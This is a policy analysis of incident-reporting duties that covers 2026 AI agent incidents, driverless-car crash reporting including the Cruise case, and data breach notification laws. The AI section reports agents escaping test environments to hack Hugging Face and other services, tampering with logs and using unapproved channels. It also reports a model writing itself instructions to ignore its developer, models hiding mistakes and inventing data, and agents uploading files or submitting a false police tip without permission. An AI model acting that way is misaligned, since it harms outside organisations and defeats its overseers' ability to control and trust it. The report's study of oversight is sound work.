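Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems case on 11 September. A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless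 tasks and to retrieve public information.

One could argue under either version that no report was due. OpenAI says nothing harmful happened. The researchers say the agents attempted an attack, but the AI Act's definition requires harm, and an unsuccessful attempt may cause none. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI is interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly. That is plausible, although in the RubyGems case OpenAI may not have noticed the activity, or recognized its importance, until the researchers published their findings.

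*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six more cases that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September under pressure from these revelations. An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries to ignore messages from the developer, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. During training, other models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data. One looked for exposed credentials on the internet and fabricated earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In three further cases, agents uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, exchanged answers through an internal software store, or shared a workbook online despite instructions to use only local files.

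The oldest of these events took place in October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. Both can be true if the October event went unnoticed until the spring, in which case much of the delay came from detecting it late.

### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes from test environments within days of OpenAI's announcement. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the other two to search their records, or to publish what they already knew.

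On 9 October Anthropic published a second account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, the models had worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

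In July, one of these models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, so it probably did little damage, but they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026). The police most needed to know, but none of the AI reporting laws would have required Anthropic to tell them about an event this small.

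The table lists the disclosures in order. The fourth column shows whether anyone is known to have filed a report under an AI reporting law.

| Made public | Event | Disclosed by | Report under an AI law | Time from event to disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | Intrusion into Hugging Face from 11 July | Hugging Face | None known | 5 days | Willison; OpenAI |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI's models behind the same intrusion | OpenAI | To the AI Office under Article 55, by early September; none in California | 10 days | OpenAI; Euractiv |
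| Late July or early August 2026 | Similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta | Each company | None known | Unknown | Constantin |
| By September 2026 | Use of a German-language website as a forum | Press reports | None to the AI Office | Unknown | Euractiv |
| 11 September 2026 | Activity on RubyGems in May | Independent researchers | None to the AI Office | About 4 months | Euractiv |
| 16 September 2026 | Six cases of misaligned behaviour | OpenAI | None known | Up to 11 months | Fried and Sabin |
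| 9 October 2026 | Actions on real websites, including the false police tip in July | Anthropic | None known | About 3 months for the tip | Anthropic |

"None known" does not rule out a confidential report to Cal OES. There are probably other incidents that no one has disclosed by name. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in a report on frontier risks.

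### Why California received no report

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California told reporters that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the intrusion caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

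That category comes closer to fitting, because the agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved and some tried to tamper with logs. But the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it and defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so it is unclear whether the incident qualifies. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring system, and that a break-in to get test answers was far from catastrophic. Someone else could reply that the test measured hacking and was not designed to provoke deception of OpenAI, and that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without their developer's knowledge makes a catastrophe more likely.

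Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the compromise that produced it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and later signed the narrower SB 53. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

The voluntary definitions gave a different result. The OECD classed the event as an incident in its AI Incidents Monitor because it judged that a malfunctioning AI system had led directly to a cyberattack on Hugging Face's infrastructure (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). This classification depended only on whether harm had occurred, not on whether the harm was serious enough to justify a legal duty.

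### Whether EU law required a report

Commentators disagree on whether Article 55 covered even the Hugging Face case. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) argues that the AI Act may not have required OpenAI's report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the event was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

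The disagreement is understandable because the intrusion does not clearly match any of the Act's four harms. Nobody was hurt. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but the Act's infrastructure category requires a serious and irreversible disruption, and Hugging Face contained the attack. The intrusion arguably caused serious harm to property. It also arguably breached laws that protect fundamental rights, which include data protection, because OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents obtained limited private data. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, provides a firmer basis because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

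Each of these arguments is weaker for the later cases. No public evidence shows that the agents took private data from RubyGems or the German-language website. If the Hugging Face event only just qualified, a company could reasonably conclude that less serious events did not.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have also raised a broader objection. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and the agents were taking part in a test. If the exemption applies, the Act does not cover incidents during testing, however severe they are.

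The exemption for models in development does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes any test in which agents reach the public internet, even if the developer never planned to let them out. The exemption may also depend on which model was involved. OpenAI says one model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a prototype for internal use only. A model already available to customers is hard to describe as in development, but a prototype that never goes on sale might stay exempt indefinitely. If so, a future incident involving only prototypes would not have to be reported. That gap would matter because developers run some of their most capable models as prototypes, and OpenAI's prototype was running with fewer safeguards than its products.

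Guidance from the Commission may not resolve this soon. According to a critique in Tech Policy Press, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents assumes a single system failing on a single occasion, while some of the gravest risks come from several systems interacting. The guidance concerns Article 73, so it would not have governed OpenAI's report, but the objection fits the Hugging Face case well because about 1,200 agents used the message board and no single agent's conduct explains the result.

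### The authorities' response

On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (*EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). In early September, the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. The RubyGems revelations followed within days.

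The AI Office then used its new powers to request information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, among other topics, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation. Constantin adds that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

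The European duty produced a single report, but it also gave the AI Office a legal basis to demand answers about incidents that companies had not reported and others had revealed. The requests also show that the Commission does not accept that testing is outside its authority, although the question is unresolved. Other developers have learned little from the process so far, because the companies' answers are not public.

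In the United States, the pressure came from officials who enforce general laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and later subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging unfair and unlawful business practices in connection with the Hugging Face hack and the company's handling of similar incidents, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. OpenAI disputes the allegations and points to its technical reports, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards.

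The lawsuit complicates the argument about confidentiality. Although OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion in California and explained it publicly in detail, it still ended up in court there. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that candour is legally risky. But silence might have been worse for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Anthropic published its October account about a week after news of the subpoena, so the legal pressure on OpenAI did not stop its closest rival from disclosing, at least at first.

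To reassure companies, the European Commission states in its reporting template that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules, and the template does not rule out using the reports for enforcement.

### Proposals for wider reporting

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Its proposal would extend the law to models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin reports that this duty would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

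The word "could" would extend the proposal to some near misses, a significant change from the present law. The duty to monitor would also discourage deliberate ignorance. The proposal is still narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably Anthropic's access to three organisations. Whether it covered the RubyGems incident would depend on whether the agents had tried to exploit a flaw, which is disputed. It would not cover the false police tip or the models that concealed mistakes from OpenAI, because neither put another organisation's confidential information at risk.

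In September, OpenAI announced its own, broader reporting framework along with the six cases. Shortly before, the company had said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

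Under its framework, OpenAI will favour transparency even when the significance of an incident is uncertain. Under a legal threshold, by contrast, a company can stay silent until it is convinced that an event qualifies. But complex cases that involve third parties go on a slower track with no fixed deadline. An incident like the Hugging Face one would go on that track, and one like the RubyGems incident probably would too. OpenAI may issue an early notice in such cases, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. Nobody outside the company can check which cases it decided not to publish, and the framework sets no penalty for leaving one out.

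METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents of this kind and have independent investigators examine the causes of the most serious ones, The Decoder reports. U.S. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents soon after OpenAI's first announcement, according to The National (2026). Congress has not passed such a requirement.

On 18 November, California's government published recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and allow the state to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. SB 53's threshold stays as it is unless the legislature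 amends it.

A lower threshold would also create work for the state. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. It calls for California to make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists the sorting of incoming reports among the early choices that will shape how the law works. If dozens of escapes became reportable, Cal OES would need people who could tell the important ones from the rest.

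### Narrow thresholds or overlapping duties

Overlapping laws cannot explain much of the lack of reporting in 2026. No known event triggered two AI reporting duties at once, so no developer had to choose between them, fill in conflicting forms or divide its engineers' time among several authorities. Reports were missing because most of these events did not cause the kind of harm that the thresholds required. Companies also took months to notice some of the events, and at OpenAI one team's observations did not reach the people who could have acted on them.

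New York and Illinois use California's definition, so if their laws had been in force in July, probably none of the three states would have received a report of the Hugging Face intrusion. The EU, which uses a different definition, did receive one. This supports the argument that a second reporting duty is useful when it covers different events, and suggests that adding duties with the same threshold makes very little difference. But this is only one case, and OpenAI may have reported to the AI Office out of caution, without being required to.

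Outsiders contributed more than any of the laws did. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and independent researchers exposed the RubyGems activity. Most of the changes in practice that followed came from direct contact or publicity. For example, after its agents exploited flaws in a supplier's software, OpenAI told the supplier about them so that it could fix them for other customers. In September the heads of leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to step up their safety efforts after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination.

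Overlap could become a problem if lawmakers lower the thresholds. If all three states adopted OpenAI's proposed wording and kept their present deadlines, a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion would require five reports. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, reports would be due to one office in New York and two in Illinois by 23 July, to the AI Office by 25 July under the Code of Practice, and to Cal OES by 4 August. OpenAI did not announce until 28 July that its agents had entered accounts on four other services, and the figure of 700 attacking agents appeared only on 26 August. The first four reports might well have left out the other accounts, and all five would probably have understated the number of agents. The Code would require OpenAI to update the AI Office, but the state laws allow amended reports without requiring them, so the American offices could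 be left with reports that OpenAI no longer considered accurate.

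## Crash reports from driverless cars

Companies have had to file overlapping reports on driverless cars for longer than on any other AI system. A company running robotaxis in San Francisco reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and to two California agencies. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy the cars, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry passengers. One crash can easily require reports to two of these agencies, whereas no known AI agent incident in 2026 triggered two reporting duties.

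### The federal order

Before 2021, manufacturers sent NHTSA quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries. They had to include a death only if someone had already alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify cars with automated systems. In June 2021 NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, which added a faster reporting requirement for two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert. A crash on a public road can be reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

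The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names, and there were 106 of them in May 2026. They include carmakers, software developers and fleet operators, so several companies could have to report the same crash to NHTSA.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The second amendment took effect on 15 May 2023, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), and governed reporting of the Cruise crash that October. The third, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several deadlines and thresholds. The table compares these two versions, based on NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

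| Event | Second amendment (2023) | Third amendment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| Crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days, if a vehicle struck the person |
| Airbag deployment only | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only | 5 days | 5 days for driverless cars; no report for driver assistance |
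| Any other crash of a driverless car | Monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| No crashes that month | Monthly confirmation | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |

A company that fails to report on time, fully and truthfully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA considered changing it again in 2026 but decided not to, as it explained that May in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

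### California's reports

California's DMV has its own threshold. Before a 2026 revision, *Reporting Collisions*, in the California Code of Regulations, gave companies testing cars on a permit ten days to report any collision that caused injury, death or any amount of damage. The rule did not cover cars that the DMV had approved for commercial deployment.

California's DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes expanded collision reporting and new data on system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Lawyers at Covington point out on their blog, Inside Global Tech, that these duties overlap with the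 federal order and with other state and local requirements.

The DMV's new rules do not change the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements. The commission requires quarterly reports, mainly about the passenger service, such as the trips that robotaxis make. It can also demand information about a particular incident, as it did after the Cruise crash.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

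On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response, and published the firm's findings in January 2024. By the time Cruise staff met officials on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The staff planned to play a video of the whole event instead of describing it, and none of them mentioned the dragging to the regulators. The lawyers concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials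 in three meetings from seeing it clearly.

Each agency received a slightly different version:

- NHTSA joined a video call on 3 October. Cruise then filed its one-day written report, which described the collision and left out the dragging. The ten-day update left it out too.
- The DMV also met Cruise on 3 October. It later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement.
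- The Public Utilities Commission heard about the crash by telephone, again without the dragging. It received the full video on 19 October, after asking for information.

Journalists saw a shorter clip that ended before the car began to pull over.

The DMV learned of the missing part from another government agency, which it did not name. The DMV asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software behaved after a collision.

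Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Cruise went further in November 2024, when it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that deferred prosecution. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Cruise paid for the first and negotiated the second with prosecutors, so neither settles what individual employees intended. Both establish that the company knew about the dragging and left it out of a written report.

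NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, with closer supervision and extra reporting for at least two years. The Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500. The three payments total about $2.1 million, probably a small part of what the omission cost Cruise. The company lost its permits in its main market within a month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

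### Whether several receivers exposed the omission

The DMV found out because one agency spoke to another. This fits the reporting decision model, in which adding authorities makes concealment harder only if they share information. It is also the clearest example in the AI cases of a second recipient catching something a company had left out.

The Cruise case is weaker evidence for overlapping reporting than it might seem. The agency that told the DMV about the dragging must already have known about it, so government did not first learn of it through overlap. Cruise gave all three regulators the same incomplete story, and all three depended on Cruise for the video. The commission, which received the video last, seems to have added nothing to the discovery.

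Overlap made more difference to how quickly regulators acted. The DMV could suspend a permit within days of seeing the footage, while NHTSA's penalty took almost a year. A company facing only the federal regulator could have kept operating longer.

Fear shaped what Cruise said, but fear of the press appears to have mattered at least as much as fear of regulators. Early coverage suggested that the Cruise car had caused the accident. According to Quinn Emanuel's review, the company's leaders were so intent on correcting this that they told everyone about the human driver and neglected what their own car had done afterwards. This was defensive reporting, but nothing in the review suggests a company with one regulator would have behaved better.

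Nor can the one-day deadline explain the omission. The relevant employees already knew the facts, and Cruise still left them out ten days later.

### Gaps in the crash data

The federal reports are public, and NHTSA updates them every month. Anyone using them has to allow for several problems, most of which NHTSA acknowledges in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

Duplicate reports are the most direct result of overlapping reporting duties. Before June 2025, a car's manufacturer, its operator and its software developer might each report the same crash. NHTSA found that these duplicates had little investigative value, although supporters of multiple reports hope that authorities will learn by comparing accounts. The duplicates also sometimes caused confusion, because staff could not immediately tell that a report described a crash they already knew about. The public files now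 carry a code linking reports of the same incident, but the code can be wrong or absent if a company enters the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. Companies have also mistakenly recorded driver assistance as full automation, and vice versa.

Redactions do more damage to learning. Companies may claim confidentiality for three items that a rival's engineers would want: the version of the automated system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA staff can read the full text, and the agency's lawyers can reject a claim, but the information stays hidden from the public until they decide. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe an investigation that found three more fatal crashes in the United States in which Tesla had reported one of its driver assistance systems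 as engaged. Redactions limited what the public could learn about them.

Even an unredacted report may contain little information. The order requires a company to report before it has verified the facts, which makes sense for an early warning. The company must then pass on important new information it receives, but it has no duty to look for any.

The reports also lack mileage, which NHTSA does not collect. An operator that reports 100 crashes may be safer than one that reports 20 if its cars drove ten times as far. California's new rules do require mileage, so the state's separate reporting duty adds data missing from the federal reports.

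The largest distortion comes from how companies detect crashes. Driverless fleets have many sensors, and their operators usually know about a collision at once. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, and some transmit little data. A manufacturer that collects detailed data will therefore report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

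Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes involving its driver assistance system, BlueCruise, according to federal accident investigators cited by Consumer Reports (2026). It learned of one in San Antonio after two weeks, from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia after a month, when the investigators contacted the company. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the data programme to transmit information about crashes.

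Tesla collects more crash data but still misses many crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device. Airbags deploy in about 18% of the crashes that American police record. Tesla has also reported crashes late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry because many of the company's reports had arrived months after the crashes, although the order required them within one or five days. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

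### Recalls, investigations and safety studies

Despite these gaps, NHTSA has used the reports to find problems. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports under the order described crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The police forces that attended the crashes might never have noticed a pattern, because the crashes were spread across the country.

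Reports also contributed to an investigation of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. NHTSA opened it in May 2024 with 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and chains. A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars, which it had already updated. The largest recall in this field came in December 2023, when Tesla agreed to change Autopilot's warnings in about two million cars. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by then, but it had begun that investigation with other evidence, so the recall did not result from the order alone.

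NHTSA says that reports on driver assistance have informed "numerous" investigations, but gives no figure. It also relies on complaints, police reports and the press, so it is hard to isolate what the order contributed. One recent investigation concerns comma.ai's driver assistance system, openpilot, and five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The order names comma.ai as a reporting company, but the agency could have learned of crashes this serious from any of its other sources.

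The reports can also reveal unexpected kinds of failure. Tesla's mid-2026 filings included a collision classed as involving a remote operator (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). A safety check of the driving software alone might miss such a case.

Other failures fall outside the order. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said that companies must quickly deal with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi can block a fire engine without crashing, in which case its operator may not have to file a federal report. California's new data on immobilised vehicles should capture some of these events. The federal government is also working on safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, as Claims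 Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports. Unlike a recall by one manufacturer, those requirements would change practice at every company.

Researchers have used the reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected from a human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The crash data came from Waymo's reports under the order, so outsiders can check the counts, but Waymo itself supplied the mileage. The comparison also depends on estimates of how many crashes are never reported by human drivers, who are under no equivalent order.

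California's collision reports have been useful to researchers too, as the benchmark that Abraham and colleagues used for the AI Incident Database.

### The argument over reporting less

NHTSA expects the 2025 changes to cut the time companies spend on reports by 39%, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let companies develop faster and spend less time on "unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

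The agency also had practical reasons. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies usually telephoned about the most serious crashes anyway, and some had complained that haste made their reports less accurate. After reading thousands of reports, NHTSA concluded that those about "fender benders" rarely contained anything it could act on. This is some of the best available evidence of reporting fatigue, or at least of wasted effort, because it comes from the people who read the reports.

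The financial savings are modest, however. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year and assumes that each takes two hours of work: one for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer systems manager and a lawyer. It estimates the total labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 per report. Some commenters questioned these estimates, but even a cost ten times higher would be far less than the penalties and lost business that Cruise suffered. Companies that report defensively probably worry much more about legal exposure and publicity than about paperwork, and a shorter form does little to address those worries.

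Critics wanted NHTSA to close gaps in crash reporting before cutting any requirements. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objected that manufacturers no longer had to report crashes involving cars with driver assistance if the only result was a tow-away. In 2026 it asked for a strong presumption that crash narratives should be public. It also wanted any manufacturer with the technical ability to monitor its cars to be required to identify and report crashes.

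NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already includes information from any source, including the press and customers. A company therefore cannot ignore a complaint because its cars sent no data. But the definition does not cover the Ford case, in which nobody at the company knew about the crash. Under the present order, a company can still avoid reporting crashes by choosing not to learn about them.

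The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, asked NHTSA to relax the reporting deadline further, from five calendar days to five business days. NHTSA refused, and also rejected a proposal to exempt driver assistance systems. It turned down requests to collect mileage, near misses and independently verified data, mostly because they would add to the reporting burden or delay reports. NHTSA argued that the order is an early warning system and that investigators can ask for more information once a crash looks suspicious.

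NHTSA acknowledges that some state reporting duties duplicate its own, and it encourages states to align their requirements. Federal policy aims to "supplant an onerous patchwork" of state laws. A single set of forms would be simpler for companies, but federal law forbids NHTSA to give state governments the confidential parts of its reports, including redacted narratives. If Congress or NHTSA displaced California's reporting rules without lifting that ban, the DMV would lose its own source of information and could not get the missing details from NHTSA.

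## Data breach notification laws

A company that loses customers' personal data in the United States must follow the notification law of every state where the affected customers live. All 50 states and the District of Columbia have such a law, and the European Union has its own. The American laws took effect at different times over 15 years, so researchers could compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

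### How the state laws spread

California's governor signed the first of these laws, Senate Bill 1386, in September 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. It requires a company that discovers unauthorised access to personal data to tell its Californian customers promptly, and it lets customers sue a company that fails to. Murciano-Goroff (2019) explains in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* that supporters hoped such laws would let people protect their bank accounts after a breach and lead companies that feared bad publicity to spend more on security.

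For two years, California was the only state with a breach notification law. Ten states followed in 2005 and 16 in 2006, according to *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020), and Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in 2018. Every other state used California's law as its template, but most changed something. A table of the 51 laws in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) shows that 33 apply when an outsider acquires the data, 14 when an outsider gains access to it, and four when someone has misused it or might. About 30 excuse the company from notifying people if it concludes that harm is unlikely.

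Deadlines vary too. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), only 20 of these laws set a deadline in days for telling consumers. The rest use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". California moved to a 30-day limit in 2025. The laws also keep changing (Verstraete and Zarsky, *Optimizing Breach Notification*, 2021), so a company cannot learn the requirements once and rely on them.

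Suppose a retailer listed on an American stock exchange loses data on customers in California, several other states and Germany. The table shows the main duties it might face, leaving out the separate federal rules for health and financial data.

| Law | Who must be told | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Affected residents, and the Attorney General if there are 500 or more of them | Someone acquires personal data without permission | 30 days for residents; the Attorney General within 15 days after that |
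| States with no fixed deadline | Affected residents and, in some states, the Attorney General | Acquisition, access or a risk of misuse, depending on the state | Without unreasonable delay, or similar wording |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The data protection authority, and affected people if the risk to them is high | Any breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours for the authority |
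| The US securities regulator's 2023 rule | Investors, through a public filing | The company determines that the incident is material | Four business days after that determination |

### Whether notification reduces harm

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) ran an early national test of these laws. They used identity theft complaints that victims had sent to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, grouped by state and half-year. Using a difference-in-differences design, they compared the change in a state's complaints after its law took effect with the change in states without one, adjusting for income, unemployment, population and other reported fraud.

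The timing of the laws looks fairly haphazard. This matters because the design would give misleading results if states had passed laws because identity theft was already rising there. States with more identity theft did not act sooner. Joe Simitian, a legislator who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

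In their published study, Romanosky and colleagues estimate that breach notification laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%. Their estimate in a manuscript version is 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%), which would mean about 13,600 fewer complaints a year. They value that reduction at $86.9 million, assuming that each theft involved the average sum of $6,383. Victims lost about $422 each, because businesses bore most of the cost.

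The result depends on some choices in the analysis. When the researchers measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total thefts, the fall was about 4% and only weakly significant. When they tracked the effect over time, they found a fall about 12 months after a law took effect, but no clear change after six or 18 months.

The size of the effect is also a little hard to believe. The complaints covered identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. Surveys that Romanosky and colleagues cite trace between 12% and 35% of cases to businesses. If the laws cut all identity theft by 6%, they must have prevented between a sixth and a half of the thefts that started with a business. Yet many people do nothing when they receive a breach notice. After a breach at ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up its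 offer of free credit monitoring. On the other hand, publicity about the laws may have led more victims to complain, which would hide part of the laws' effect. The researchers adjusted for newspaper coverage of identity theft and got similar results.

Bisogni and Asghari repeated the test with data from 2005 to 2017. They considered difference-in-differences unreliable because states with and without laws were already following different trends. They instead used a Bayesian multilevel model, which lets each state have its own level of identity theft but pulls the estimates towards a common average. The estimated reduction in identity theft shrank to 2.5%, plus or minus three percentage points, so the true effect may be zero. In their model, a single breach of many millions of records could easily outweigh the benefit of a law.

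Vaaler and Greenwood studied data up to 2019 and found a similar pattern. The scale of identity theft fell in the years to 2010 but did not change significantly over the whole period. The number and size of data breaches did not fall either, whichever type of law a state had. All three studies take their identity theft figures from the Federal Trade Commission, so any fault in its data would affect all of them.

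The finding about breaches is harder to interpret than the one about identity theft, because researchers can only count breaches that become known. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and half become known. If a new law reduces breaches to 80 but raises the share that become known to 62.5%, the count stays at 50 despite the improvement. Romanosky and colleagues declined to analyse breach numbers for this reason.

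*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* also compares companies before and after state laws took effect, but it reports significantly fewer breaches afterwards, especially at companies that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. A disclosure law should increase the number of known breaches, so a fall is stronger evidence of prevention than an unchanged number would be. But companies could also have had fewer breaches to disclose because they deliberately looked less hard for them. The new appointments and improved controls make that explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

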